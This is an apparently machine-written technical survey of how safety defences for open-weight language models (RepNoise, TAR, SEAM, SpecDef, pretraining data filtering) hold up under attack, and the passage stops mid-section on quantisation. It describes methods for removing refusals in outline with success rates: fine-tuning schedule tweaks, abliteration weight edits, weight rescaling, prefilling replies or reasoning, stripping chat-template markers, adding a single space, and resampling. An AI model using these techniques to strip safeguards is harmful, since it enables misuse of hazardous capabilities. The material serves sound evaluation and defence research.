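Five failed runs in a row are weak evidence that a defence works, because an attack that succeeds almost half the time could still produce them. To show that the attacker's overall chance of success is below 5%, a tester needs about sixty failed runs for each attempt the attacker will make. Few testers can run that many on a large model. Even 300 failures would cover only one attack configuration, repeated with different seeds. Finding out why the runs failed, then building an attack that avoids the cause, is usually more useful.

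### Replacing the trainer

The developers of RepNoise and TAR had each written their own trainer, the program that feeds examples to a model and updates its weights. Qi and colleagues replaced these with the standard trainer from Hugging Face, a company whose open-source libraries are widely used. Attacks on RepNoise then succeeded more consistently and left the defended model as harmful as the undefended one. Attacks on TAR also became more stable and generally more successful.

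A fault in RepNoise's original code probably contributed. Training examples differ in length, so the software fills up the short ones with meaningless padding tokens, which the trainer is supposed to ignore. RepNoise's trainer instead counted both the padding and the user's questions as text to learn. Part of the simulated attacker's training therefore went into predicting padding, while the replacement code trained the model only on the answers.

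The two experiments used different trainers and, according to an appendix, different ways of generating the model's answers. The original always took the most likely token, while the new experiment sampled at random. The paper's main text lists the trainer as the only difference. The comparison therefore shows that the result depended on the test software, but it doesn't show how much of the change came from the padding.

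Qi and colleagues also found that about 75% of the test questions in the RepNoise evaluation appeared in the data used to train the defence and to attack it. This overlap could favour either the defence or the attacker, since both had seen the questions before. Qi and colleagues therefore repeated the attack with separate training and test questions, and again found no significant difference between the models with and without RepNoise.

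Bugs in the attack code can go unnoticed for a long time because they usually make the defence look stronger. Developers have little reason to look for a bug when an attack fails as they hoped it would.

### A different learning-rate schedule

A learning-rate schedule raises or lowers the learning rate during training. One of the TAR developers' own attacks gave erratic results and sometimes failed. Qi and colleagues changed only its schedule, so that training started more gently and tapered off towards the end. The revised attack recovered most of the model's accuracy on the biosecurity questions every time. By their estimate, it needed the same amount of computation as the original, about 8.8 × 10^17 operations. The original test had therefore assumed that an attacker would use the developers' schedule.

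They found this attack by studying failed attacks. In the original attacks, the model's loss shot up within the first few steps because the gradients (the corrections that training computes at each step) were enormous. They suspected that these corrections moved the weights so far that the rest of the attack could not repair the damage to the model. With a gentler start, the jump largely disappeared and the loss fell smoothly. On this account, some of TAR's protection comes from an instability at the start of training, which careful engineers would try to avoid even if they had never heard of TAR.

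TAR's developers knew about a similar problem. Their earlier choice of L_TR had taught the model to make the attacker's loss explode in the first few steps and then let it fall again, so they adopted the entropy version to spread the effect over the whole attack. They later showed that the model's predictions stayed close to maximum entropy for roughly 200 steps of one attack, and took this as clear evidence that the objective worked as intended. This result is also consistent with the instability explanation. All six simulated attacks started at the full learning rate, so TAR did not train the model against attacks that start at a lower one.

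### Measuring what the model still knows

The tests so far changed the attack, but Qi and colleagues also changed how they measured hazardous knowledge. They found that the first released TAR model had kept more of this knowledge than the standard test showed, even before any fine-tuning. The standard test gives the model a plain question and counts as its answer whichever of the letters A to D the model gives the highest probability. When the researchers put the same questions into the chat template of Llama 3, the model TAR was built on, the TAR model tended to reply in sentences. Its accuracy was above 45% whether human labellers or another model, GPT-4o, judged these replies.

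An even smaller change had an effect. The table shows accuracy on the biosecurity questions when the tester reads only the probabilities of the four answer letters. The opening marker is a special token that marks the start of a text.

| Model | Plain question | With opening marker | With chat template | With both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 71.1% | 73.2% | 56.5% | 50.2% |
| TAR, first release | 24.0% | 39.8% | 30.0% | 35.4% |
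| TAR, second release | 28.1% | 24.3% | 25.1% | 25.1% |

The undefended model's score drops by about 15 points in the chat template, although its knowledge has not changed. This suggests that the letter method underestimates a model's knowledge when the model tends to answer in sentences. A low score can come from the scoring method as well as the safeguard.

The developers made the second release because their "retain" data, the examples on which the model is supposed to keep its abilities, contained a good deal of the biology that TAR was supposed to suppress. They reported this contamination on 14 October 2024 in a notice in *tamper-resistance*, the project's code repository (Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues, 2024). They cleaned the data and trained a new model by the same method, and its accuracy no longer rises when the prompt format changes.

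Qi and colleagues tested whether a score that stays low in every format means that the knowledge is gone. They fine-tuned the models on data that should not contain that knowledge, because unrelated data cannot restore information a model has really lost. For RepNoise, 100 harmless examples were enough to bring back much of the model's willingness to answer harmful questions. This conflicts with Rosati and colleagues' report that RepNoise could mitigate attacks of this kind. Training the second release of TAR on biology text from the retain data recovered much of its accuracy on the hazardous questions.

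The argument is weaker for TAR, because a language model had sorted the biology texts and may have let some relevant ones through. Harmless training also doesn't always undo TAR. When TAR's developers fine-tuned a TAR model on economics, accuracy on the biosecurity questions rose only from 28.1% to 30.1%.

### What the model lost

TAR's developers acknowledged that the method reduces a model's general ability, which they measured mainly with MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam. Qi and colleagues found a similar drop on MMLU but a much larger one on tests where the model has to write out its answer.

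| Test | Undefended | TAR, first release | TAR, second release |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU (multiple choice) | 65.7 | 55.7 | 55.0 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 74.4 | 1.5 | 4.8 |
| BBH (varied hard tasks) | 56.1 | 3.4 | 24.9 |
| HumanEval (programming) | 54.7 | 4.0 | 21.1 |
| SORRY-Bench (harmful requests answered) | 22.2 | 58.3 | 32.2 |

On many of these questions, the TAR models produced strings of unrelated words. The last row shows that both releases also complied with more harmful requests than the original model did. The researchers suspect that TAR's training partly erased the earlier refusal training.

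Cleaning the data also made the model's answers less fluent. Qi and colleagues asked 100 harmless biology questions, such as "What is microbiology?", and measured the fluency of the answers by their perplexity, which measures how poorly another language model predicts the text. The undefended model scored 3.8, the first TAR release 5.0 and the second 16.4. The second release was better at withholding hazardous biology, but it often couldn't explain ordinary biology either. An evaluator who looks only at the score on hazardous questions cannot tell whether a model has lost specific knowledge or is damaged more generally, so a claim of durability also needs tests of written answers in related harmless subjects.

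### What TAR's developers changed

TAR's developers confirmed that its robustness at 1,000 steps varies with the order of the data, and they redesigned their tests. For biosecurity, the later version of the paper lists 26 attacks of 500 steps, each run with three seeds. Average accuracy after these attacks was 35.2%. The loss stayed high for 500 steps in all five data orders the developers plotted, and became much more variable after that.

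The abstract of *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* also changed. The August 2024 version stated that adversaries could not remove the safeguards "even after thousands of steps of fine-tuning". The version published in 2025 at ICLR, a machine-learning conference, replaced "thousands" with "hundreds". The sentence that called tamper resistance "a tractable problem" now states only that progress on it is possible.

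These are substantial corrections, and the narrower claim fits the evidence much better, but it covers a weaker attacker. In the original threat model, 1,000 to 5,000 steps was a reasonable limit on the attacker's computing, and a real attacker could continue past 500. Qi and colleagues used four data-centre graphics cards, each capable of several hundred trillion operations a second. The extra 500 steps needed to reach 1,000 should take minutes on that hardware.

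Averaging over three seeds is better than using a single run, but it can still hide a successful attack. Runs that end at 25%, 25% and 65% average 38%, which looks like a partial defence, although the attacker now has a model that scores 65%. Reporting the highest score alongside the average would solve this without extra runs.

The re-tests do not refute the narrower claim, because Qi and colleagues ran their attacks on TAR for 1,000 steps. The developers' later list includes some attacks that start gradually but omits the schedule that had worked every time, so neither paper reports whether that schedule also succeeds within 500 steps.

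## Testing open-weight models against changes the defence did not foresee

The re-tests of RepNoise and TAR varied how the attacker fine-tuned the model. Kuo and colleagues noticed that an attacker may not need to fine-tune at all, and tested TAR and a newer defence, SEAM, which depends even more on the attacker fine-tuning the model.

### SEAM

Wang, Zhu and Wang (2025), in *Self-Destructive Language Models*, designed SEAM so that harmful fine-tuning damages the model's general ability. Let *g_a* be the gradient of the model's error on harmful answers and *g_b* the gradient of its error on harmless ones. An attacker's training step moves the weights by −η·*g_a*, where η is the learning rate. If the step is small, the error on harmless text changes by about

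> −η · (g_a · g_b) = −η · |g_a| · |g_b| · cos(g_a, g_b).

The cosine is 1 when the two gradients point the same way and −1 when they point in opposite directions. SEAM tries to make it negative. The change in error is then positive, so each step towards harmful answers makes the model worse at harmless tasks. The full objective is

> loss = ℓ_unlearn + α · ℓ_refuse + β · cos(g_a, g_b).

Lowering ℓ_unlearn makes the model worse at producing harmful answers, so the attacker needs more steps and does more damage to the model. ℓ_refuse is the model's error on refusals, and including it also keeps the model's general ability from collapsing during SEAM's own training.

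Wang and colleagues gave their simulated attackers the weights and varied the learning rate, optimiser, amount of data and type of fine-tuning. They counted an attack as successful only if the harmfulness score rose above 10% while average ability, which started at about 51%, stayed above 30%. No attack on Llama-2-7B succeeded in their main comparison. One succeeded in a separate test, where SEAM had trained on only half of the categories of harm and the attacker used the other half. That attack, at the lowest learning rate, left a harmfulness score of 11.7% and average ability of 49.7%. Their threat model covers only supervised fine-tuning, and they left to future work attacks that pursue a harmful task while preserving the model's abilities. The damage to the model also depends on the attacker training it, which is a compliance assumption.

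### Attacks without fine-tuning

Kuo and colleagues trained their own SEAM and TAR versions of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and tested them against two well-known attacks, using BeaverTails, a public set of harmful questions. Abliteration edits the weights, without training, to weaken an internal signal associated with refusal. Prefilling starts the model's reply with a few compliant words. The table shows attack success rates.

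| Attack | No added safeguard | SEAM | TAR |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 13% | 2% | 5% |
| Prefilling | 20% | 6% | 9% |
| One weight edit, chosen in advance | not reported | 58% | 6% |
| Best of ten edits, chosen in advance | not reported | 70% | 15% |
| Best of 96 edits for each question | 85% | 73% | 26% |

SEAM failed against a single edit. The edit barely reduced the model's general ability (its MMLU score fell from 63.0% to 61.5%), so the attacker avoided the damage that SEAM is designed to cause.

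The result for TAR is harder to interpret. A single edit barely raised the success rate, and the 26% figure counts a question as answered if any of 96 edited models answered it. An attacker can also try 96 edits, but testing this way gives the scoring model 96 chances per question to misclassify a useless answer as harmful. If it did so 0.3% of the time, and the errors were independent, the measured success rate would be 1 − 0.997^96 ≈ 25% even if every attack had failed. Errors on the same question are probably not independent, so the real effect should be smaller.

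The scorer may also matter a great deal. In a later experiment, Kuo and colleagues used a different scoring model and a separate set of BeaverTails questions, and the weight edit succeeded against TAR 83% of the time. The base model matters too. On a small Gemma model from Google, the edit raised TAR's rate from 5% to 76%. The TAR version of Llama scored 47.4% on MMLU, compared with 68.0% for the original, so it may have resisted partly because it was less capable.

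That later experiment also included a fine-tuning attack in which only a tenth of the examples were harmful. SEAM lowered the attack's success rate slightly, from 76.6% to 73.4%. Wang and colleagues had reported much better protection against mixed data. When a fifth of the examples were harmful, the harmfulness score was 9.5% with SEAM and 76.6% for the undefended model. The two tests used different models, harmless data and scorers, so it is unclear which difference mattered.

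Kuo and colleagues proposed a fix, abliteration-resistant tuning (ART), which simulates the weight edit during training and adjusts the original weights so that the edited model is worse at giving harmful answers. TAR takes a similar approach but simulates a different attack. On the Gemma model, ART lowered the edit's success rate from 93% to 49% when used alone, from 80% to 64% when combined with SEAM, and from 76% to 55% when combined with TAR. Used alone, it made the model wrongly refuse 11% of harmless requests, up from none.

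On Llama, ART alone reduced the edit's success rate from 99% to 65% but did nothing against fine-tuning. When ART was combined with TAR, the success rate was 67% for the edit and 43% for fine-tuning. Training against a simulated attack therefore gave partial protection against that attack, and the developers had to simulate the second attack as well to protect against it. Kuo and colleagues concluded that robust safety will require removing the harmful knowledge itself.

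### Searching for the worst attack

A tester can reduce the influence of their own choices by having software search for strong attacks. In *TamperBench*, Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) ran nine types of attack against 21 open-weight models. Eight used fine-tuning, including two on harmless data, and the ninth altered the model's internal representations while it ran. For each pair of model and attack, the software tried 40 configurations and kept the most harmful one that lowered the model's score on MMLU-Pro, a harder successor to MMLU, by no more than a tenth.

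They measured harm with StrongREJECT, which scores each answer from 0 to 1 based on whether it complies and how specific and convincing it is. The most harmful attack on each model scored above 0.74. Preliminary searches on two larger models, with 32 and 70 billion parameters, found attacks scoring 0.88 and 0.93.

The cap on lost ability excludes attacks that make a model compliant but of little use to an attacker. Without the cap, the search lowered Qwen3-8B's MMLU-Pro score from 59% to 18%.

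Five of the 21 models were defended versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct, using weights released by the defences' developers. TAR did best, lowering the worst score from the undefended model's 0.88 to 0.76. But its MMLU-Pro score was only about 0.18 before any attack, compared with 0.45 for the undefended model. Answers in the wrong format accounted for 0.08 of that drop, and wrong answers for the rest. Since the cap applies to each model's own starting score, TAR's 0.76 measures harmful answers from a much weaker model.

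A second experiment shows how much a result can depend on the strength of the attack. Hossain and colleagues tuned two defences against a weakened attack that ran for at most 64 steps and used 2% harmful data. One of them, Booster, cut the harm score on Qwen3-8B from 0.56 to 0.07. Against the full-strength attack, neither defence got the score below 0.82 on any of the three models tested. A real attacker could use more harmful data and more steps than the weakened attack did.

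The search's nine attack types do not include the weight edit that worked against SEAM, and forty trials can miss a better configuration. The study also covers only defences that make models refuse.

*TamperTest* (Dahlgren and Muhamed, 2026) accounts for lost ability in a different way. It measures a model every 100 steps during a 500-step attack, multiplies its safety (the share of hazardous biology questions it gets wrong) by its ability, and averages the product over the attack. TAR scored 0.145, the lowest of eleven models. Its average safety was 0.917, so it answered only about 8% of the questions correctly. That is well below what guessing would score, so the model must often have failed to give a valid answer.

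This score is good for detecting defences that work by breaking the model, but it is less useful for judging misuse. It averages results across all checkpoints (saved copies of the model), whereas an attacker can keep the most useful one. Models also rank higher if they started with little knowledge of dangerous biology, whether or not they resist tampering.

### Slowing down fine-tuning

Some defences accept that the attacker will fine-tune and try to make it take too long. Rosati, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety*, worked out how far this can go. (Domenic Rosati also led the work on RepNoise.) They focus on curvature, which measures how quickly the slope of the loss changes as the weights move. Where curvature is high, large steps overshoot, so training needs a low learning rate. If *L* is the highest curvature, *D* the distance from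 the starting weights to a solution, and the loss is convex (shaped like a single bowl), the best method that uses only gradients is guaranteed to get within ε of the lowest loss in about

> √(2 · L · D² / ε) − 1 steps.

Raising *L* by a factor of 10,000 therefore multiplies the number of steps by about 100. It can also lower the usable learning rate so far that limited numerical precision makes the updates ineffective.

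Rosati and colleagues' method, SpecDef, multiplies some of the largest components of selected weight matrices and adds layers that cancel the effect on the output. The model gives the same answers, but its curvature is much higher. They applied SpecDef to a Llama model that another method had already made worse at hazardous biology. At a multiplier of 10,000, training broke down at all five learning rates they tried.

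The analysis assumes that the attacker's optimiser uses gradients and the best available learning rate, and that the loss is smooth. The formula also requires convexity, at least near the solution. Real fine-tuning often uses adaptive optimisers, which scale the step for each weight separately. The main analysis leaves these out because their guaranteed speeds are no better, but in the experiments small multipliers sometimes sped them up. Optimisers that estimate curvature did not defeat SpecDef at large multipliers, although they might be expected to compensate for it.

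A more important assumption is that the attacker keeps the model's structure as released. Rosati and colleagues prove that, for networks with bounded inputs and components that respond smoothly enough, a defender can raise curvature without limit only by changing the weight matrices. They then prove that an attacker can undo this. If *M* is the largest amplification by any weight matrix in an *n*-layer network, the attacker can reduce it to

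> M^(1/k) by adding at most (k − 1) · n layers.

With *M* = 10,000 and *k* = 4, the largest amplification falls to 10. If the defender squares *M* to 100 million, the attacker needs *k* = 8 for the same result. The *k* an attacker needs therefore grows only with the logarithm of the defender's multiplier *M*. An even simpler attack on SpecDef itself is to recognise the cancelling layers and merge them back into the model. SpecDef's developers say it is not secure against an attacker who can do this, and they recommend this kind of defence mainly for preventing accidental misuse.

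SpecDef also does not protect against attacks that don't involve training, because it leaves the model's answers unchanged. Any protection against such attacks has to come from the method applied before SpecDef.

The same paper re-tested ten earlier defences with different learning rates, counting how many training steps an attack needed before the model answered more than 60% of the WMDP biology questions correctly. At the lowest rate, a TAR model scored only 30.7% after 510 steps. At the four higher rates, it took between 66 and 126 steps on average to pass 60%. A tester who used only the lowest rate would have judged TAR durable.

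### Never teaching the knowledge

All the defences discussed so far try to suppress knowledge that a model has already learned. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) instead kept such knowledge out of pretraining, the first and longest stage of training. They trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, some on all the data and some on data filtered to remove documents related to biological threats. Their stricter filter removed every document containing at least two terms from a blocklist, which was 8.42% of the pretraining documents. Filtering used less than 1% of the computation needed for training, and the filtered models did no worse on unrelated tests.

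O'Brien and colleagues first had to fix the standard test, the WMDP biology questions. Always choosing the longest answer gets 46% of them right, so a model can score well without the knowledge being tested. They removed questions that other models could answer from the options alone. They also used a second format, in which the model rates each possible answer separately and so cannot compare them.

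The filtered models substantially resisted up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on about 300 million tokens of biology text, more than ten times as much as the post-training defences withstood. Training on unrelated Wikipedia text did not restore the filtered models' missing knowledge, but it quickly undid circuit breaking, a defence that disrupts the model's activations on harmful text. Because unrelated text cannot teach a model dangerous biology, the Wikipedia test gives better evidence that the knowledge is missing than a low test score does.

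Filtering training data does not stop a model from using information that someone gives it. When O'Brien and colleagues put a relevant scientific abstract into the prompt, the filtered models answered questions about it well. Adding circuit breaking helped, but no combination of defences withstood an attack that combined fine-tuning with supplied documents. The researchers also expect filtering to work better for precise knowledge than for tendencies such as writing toxic text, which a model can learn without specific facts. Their models were small and had no chat training, and they warn that stronger attacks probably exist.

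Two later papers found faster attacks. In Rosati and colleagues' learning-rate tests, the strictly filtered model passed 60% after about 126 steps at the highest rate. That is far fewer than 10,000, but the two figures are not directly comparable. The unfiltered model had reached about 50% on the standard test when O'Brien and colleagues stopped training it, so an attack that takes the filtered model past 60% does more than restore what filtering removed. Some of the gain may come from practice with multiple-choice questions.

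In the second paper, *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models*, Rosati, Carbo and colleagues (2026) point out that the same model can be written with many different sets of weights. Suppose its output depends on two weights, *u* and *v*, only through their product. Multiplying *u* by *c* and dividing *v* by *c* doesn't change the model's answers. But under plain gradient descent, each step then changes the original *u* by 1/*c*² times as much and the original *v* by *c*² times as much, so the model learns at a different speed even though it contains the same information.

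They rescaled the *Deep Ignorance* models this way and fine-tuned each for 293 steps. The rescaling takes one pass over some of the weights and needs no extra data. The table gives averages over three seeds.

| Model | Accuracy on the attacker's training questions | Accuracy on new questions |
|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 68.9% | 60.0% |
| Filtered | 58.5% | 45.3% |
| Filtered, rescaled to learn faster | 69.3% | 54.0% |
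| Unfiltered, rescaled to learn slower | 61.5% | 42.7% |

The paper calls the original resistance "simply artifacts" of how the developers wrote the model's weights. The results do not fully support this. On new questions, which are the better test of knowledge, the rescaled filtered model was still six points behind the unfiltered one, although three seeds are too few to tell whether that gap is real. The experiment also applied the helpful rescaling only to the filtered model. The paper limits its conclusion to these runs and this amount of training. The experiment does show that filtering's measured advantage depended partly on the attacker accepting the weights as released.

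The paper also proves that removing information is not enough to guarantee slow relearning. A model can have useful internal features but a last layer that ignores them and always gives the same output. That output reveals nothing about the right answer, yet in one of the paper's examples a single training step restores the lost ability. Showing that a model lacks some knowledge therefore does not by itself show how long an attacker would need to teach it.

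*DETER* (Glarou and Jaggi, 2026) filtered out medical text and also actively suppressed medical knowledge during pretraining. To match an unfiltered model's performance on medical papers, an attacker needed over 20 times as many fine-tuning tokens as with filtering alone. The model had one billion parameters, and the test still needs to be repeated with rescaled weights.

Evidence from models trained on biological data is mixed. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) reports that removing viral proteins from the training data worked better in larger models, up to three billion parameters, and that recovering the lost ability also required more resources. But *Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models* (2025) found that attackers may still recover filtered abilities by fine-tuning or by probing (reading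 information from a model's internal activations). Probing doesn't change the model's weights, so a test that only counts fine-tuning steps would miss it.

### What the attacks cost

Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) observe in their review of the field, *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, that developers often report resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of fine-tuning examples. When outside teams test post-training defences, the best resist only around several hundred fine-tuning steps. The gap is somewhat smaller than it looks because the units differ. A step usually processes several examples, so 300 steps with 16 examples each would use 4,800 examples. Hossain and colleagues restate both figures in steps, which makes the gap look larger. A claim of durability should give the number of steps, the examples per step and the total tokens.

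Casper and colleagues say that even thousands of steps may take only minutes and cost tens of dollars. They consider it unclear whether any defence can yet create a meaningful barrier to misuse. The longest attacks in *Deep Ignorance* took about 17 hours on two data-centre graphics cards, which would cost about $100 at an assumed rental price of $3 per card per hour.

O'Brien and colleagues suggest that good training data may be harder to get than computing time. The WMDP datasets and tests cost over $200,000 to make, and they estimate that collecting suitable data for an attack could cost tens of thousands of dollars. Truly dangerous material might require more expertise. Casper and colleagues cite several studies showing that the contents of the training data strongly affect how well an attack works. It is not well understood how much effort an effective attack dataset would take, but the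 cost falls sharply once someone shares one. An attacker who has the relevant papers can also put them in the prompt and skip the training, although O'Brien and colleagues note that the model may then add little to what the attacker could learn by reading them.

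## Testing refusals outside the official chat format

Someone who downloads a model can change how they run it without changing its weights. Developers usually train a model to refuse inside one chat template, often with a fixed **system prompt** (instructions that come before the conversation). They test it at full precision with the recommended sampling settings. For an open-weight model, these conditions are all compliance assumptions, and a user can break most of them in minutes, sometimes by accident.

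### Refusals only a few tokens deep

Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, offer an explanation for much of this fragility. (Xiangyu Qi also led the re-tests of RepNoise and TAR.) They compared the chat versions of Llama-2-7B and Gemma-7B with their base models, which have had no safety training. For 330 harmful requests they obtained harmful answers from a jailbroken model, then measured how differently the chat model and the base model predicted each token of those answers:

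> D_k = Σ_v P_chat(v | x, y_<k) · log [ P_chat(v | x, y_<k) / P_base(v | x, y_<k) ].

Here *x* is the request, *y_<k* is the part of the harmful answer before position *k*, and *v* runs over every possible next token. D_k, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is zero when the two models make the same prediction. It was large for the first few tokens and much smaller after that, so safety training had mainly changed how the models begin a reply.

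A changed beginning is enough to do well on an ordinary test. The Llama-2 base model gave harmful answers to 68.6% of the requests. When Qi and colleagues made it start with a refusal phrase, the rate fell to between 2.1% and 16.4%, depending on the phrase. The probability of a harmful answer *h* with tokens h₁, h₂ and so on is a product:

> P(h | x) = P(h₁ | x) · P(h₂, h₃, … | x, h₁).

Training can bring the probability of a harmful answer close to zero by lowering only the first factor, the probability of the harmful opening h₁. If the user supplies h₁, only the second factor matters, which is the probability that the model continues harmfully from there. Ordinary safety training does little to lower it, because people don't write example replies that start to help and then refuse. A model that always opens with a refusal also almost never produces the harmful openings that training would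 penalise. Llama-2-7B-Chat continued harmfully 42.1% of the time when given the first five tokens of a harmful answer, and 57.0% of the time when given the first 40.

### Changing the template

Jiang, Xu and colleagues (2024) observed in *ChatBug* that users can ignore the chat template a model has to follow. They sent 520 harmful requests to eight models in the official format, then without the template's markers, and separately with the start of the reply already supplied. Another model, Llama Guard 2, judged whether the answers were harmful. For the last column, an uncensored model wrote the start of the reply to each request.

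| Model | Official format | Markers removed | Start of reply supplied |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna | 3.7% | 40.4% | 95.2% |
| Mistral | 22.9% | 55.6% | 90.4% |
| Llama-2 | 0.0% | 12.7% | 31.3% |
| Llama-3 | 0.0% | 50.0% | 94.1% |
| GPT-3.5 | 6.3% | 76.9% | 66.0% |
| Gemini | 2.1% | interface did not allow it | 91.0% |
| Claude 2.1 | 0.0% | interface did not allow it | 80.0% |
| Claude 3 | 0.0% | interface did not allow it | 48.1% |

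Swapping in another model's template worked about as well as removing the markers on Vicuna (37.9%) and GPT-3.5 (77.7%), but much worse on Mistral, Llama-2 and Llama-3. Llama-3 gave harmful answers at most 1.5% of the time in two other models' templates, so a tester who tried only those templates would have concluded that its refusals didn't depend on format. The results also depended on the scorer. Without the markers, 90.6% of Vicuna's replies contained no stock refusal phrase, but Llama Guard 2 judged fewer than half of those replies harmful.

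Jiang and colleagues also tried a system prompt that reminded Vicuna to be responsible. It lowered the rate without markers from 40.4% to 16.3%, but lowered the rate with an opening tailored to the request only from 88.5% to 86.2%. Anyone running the model locally can also delete the prompt.

*Single Character Perturbations Break LLM Alignment* (Lin, Brown and colleagues, 2024) reports an even smaller change, discovered through a mistake in another experiment. Lin and colleagues added one space to the end of the template and sent 100 harmful requests to eight open models of six to eight billion parameters. The share of answers without a refusal rose from 3% to 100% for Vicuna, from 8% to 62% for ChatGLM and from 21% to 58% for Mistral. MPT went from 15% to 21%, which could be chance with so few requests. Llama-2 stayed at 0% and Llama-3 reached only 3%. The researchers checked 80 outputs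 by hand and agreed with the automatic scoring on 74.

After a lone space, most of the models began a numbered list instead of a refusal. Lin and colleagues attribute this to how software splits text into tokens. Spaces usually merge with the word that follows, so a space on its own is rare in training text and tends to come before a number. Llama-2 was unaffected because it normally produces a space as its first token anyway. To test this explanation, the researchers fine-tuned Vicuna on 1,000 ordinary answers that began with a space. The attack then succeeded 23% of the time, compared with 99% after the same fine-tuning without the spaces, but attacks that used punctuation marks instead of a space still worked. An engineer could add such a space without noticing, and only four of the eight models' papers described the template used in training.

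These figures are for models that are now at least two years old. The more recent evidence is mostly about the last column of the table.

### Supplying the start of the reply

In *Exposing the Systematic Vulnerability of Open-Weight Models to Prefill Attacks*, Struppek, Gleave and Pelrine (2026) tested 50 open-weight models, including DeepSeek-R1, GPT-OSS, Kimi-K2-Thinking and GLM-4.7. They used 179 clearly harmful requests, mostly about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. For each request they tried 23 kinds of opening, with five versions of each, and counted an attempt as successful only if two scoring models both rated the answer as strongly helpful for causing harm. As a control, they also sent each request 115 times with no opening, so that the scorers had as many chances to make a mistake as they did with the openings.

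When the attacker could try every opening, the attack succeeded on close to 100% of requests for nearly all the models. Larger models generally resisted the attack no better than smaller ones. In the control, which supplied no openings, DeepSeek-R1 still answered 83% of the requests at least once. The 2024 finding therefore still holds for recent open-weight models, and on a harder set of requests.

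Across six recent models, an opening that stated generic agreement succeeded on 19.6% of requests on average, while the most effective kind of opening succeeded on 73.7%. A tester who reused the best-known opening from 2024 could easily conclude that developers had nearly solved the problem.

Two models, GPT-OSS-120B and Qwen3-Next Thinking, initially resisted more than the rest. Both write out their reasoning before they answer. When Struppek and colleagues supplied the start of this reasoning to GPT-OSS-120B, the attack succeeded on only 25% of requests. Making the model skip its reasoning raised success to at least 99%, but also lowered its mathematics score by between 10 and 54 percentage points with most openings. An opening that imitated the model's own safety check succeeded on 92.2% of requests and lowered the score by only 4.8 points. Against Qwen3-Next Thinking, a tailored opening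 raised success from about 32% to 54.8%, and ending the reasoning early raised it to 83.8%. Both models therefore resisted standard openings, but their resistance didn't hold against an attacker who had looked at how the model normally replies and adapted the attack.

Several of the other reasoning models wrote the harmful material in their reasoning and then refused in the final answer. Struppek and colleagues counted these cases as successful attacks. That is right for a downloaded model, because the user can read the reasoning. A hosted service that hides the reasoning might not leak it, so the correct score for the same model can differ between the two settings.

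### Training deeper refusals

Qi and colleagues tried to directly lower the second factor in their product. They wrote 256 training examples in which a reply starts harmfully and then turns into a refusal, and fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on these together with ordinary instructions. The refusal came immediately in half of the draws and after 1 to 100 harmful tokens in the rest.

| Attack | Before | After |
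|---|---|---|
| Start of reply supplied, 5 tokens | 42.1% | 2.8% |
| Start of reply supplied, 40 tokens | 57.0% | 4.5% |
| Optimised nonsense text added to the request | 36.5% | 18.4% |
| Varied sampling settings | 54.9% | 11.3% |

The model remained nearly as useful, winning 49.5% of comparisons with a reference model, down from 51.8%. The gains in the first two rows are the least surprising, since the tested openings were shorter than the longest ones in training. The gains on the other two attacks are better evidence that the refusals had become deeper in general. Fine-tuning on harmful data still broke the model's refusals.

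Jiang and colleagues trained Vicuna on their own attacks. After 20 passes through the data, none of the attacks succeeded on more than 6.4% of requests, but the model's score on a conversation test fell from 6.28 to 6.02 out of 10. They tested on held-out requests but used the same kinds of attack, so the result doesn't cover a different kind of opening. The 2026 tests show how much a different opening can matter.

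A newer training method orders its examples in stages. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) measured how strongly this method suppressed each token of a harmful answer, and found about three times as much total suppression as with standard preference training. Between token positions 20 and 100, average suppression was 9.0, compared with 3.3 for standard training. The resulting models were also better at resisting attacks that supply the opening of the answer.

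These remedies change the weights, so anyone who downloads the model gets them too. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) instead relies on the software that runs the model. It found that the internal signs that a model has recognised harm are concentrated in the template markers that introduce its reply. If the software inserts those markers again partway through an answer, the signs become easy to read, and they get clearer as a harmful answer gets longer. A hosted provider could use this to stop a reply at any point, but a local user can run software that never inserts the markers.

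### Changing the sampling settings

In 2023, Yangsibo Huang and colleagues showed that an attacker could get harmful answers from open chat models just by varying the sampling settings and generating many replies. When Qi and colleagues ran this attack on Llama-2-7B-Chat, it succeeded on 54.9% of their 330 requests and on 84.3% of the requests from Huang's study.

Howard, Su and colleagues (2026), in *Refusal-Gated Decoding*, tested one of these settings, *temperature*, on seven newer models, including versions of Qwen3.8 and Gemma 4. Temperature controls how often the software picks tokens that the model considers unlikely. They first recorded which of 2,650 prompts each model refused when the software always took the most likely token. At a high temperature, the models still refused those prompts 91.9% of the time on average. The lowest rate, 84.0%, came from Qwen3.8-27B on a set of jailbreak-style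 prompts.

An attacker can sample more than once, though, just as they can repeat a fine-tuning run. If each reply independently had an 8.1% chance of not being a refusal, ten replies would include at least one non-refusal for about 57% of prompts. The measured share of prompts with at least one coherent non-refusal was lower, between 14.5% and 38.2% depending on the model, partly because failures cluster on certain prompts and partly because the 8.1% includes gibberish. Some of the refused prompts were harmless, so not every non-refusal was dangerous. These results aren't directly comparable with the 2023 attack, which searched over several settings, but they show that a test needs more than one reply per request.

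Howard and colleagues' remedy has the software first generate the most likely opening. If that opening is a refusal, the user gets it. Otherwise, the software discards the opening and samples normally. This kept 98.3% of refusals and added 2% to 4% to the typical response time. It protects a host's users from accidental failures at high temperature, but it doesn't help anyone who publishes a model's weights, because the safeguard is in the sampling software.

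Many safety studies don't vary these settings. *What Matters For Safety Alignment?* (2026) states that it kept the defaults for every open model. This is a sensible way to compare models, but the resulting refusal rates apply only to users who also keep the defaults.

### Running the model at lower precision

Quantisation differs from the other changes because most people who do it mean no harm and want the model to fit on a laptop. *The model you audit is not the model you ship* (Ferrara, 2026) notes that developers evaluate models at full precision and that people rarely recheck the compressed version.

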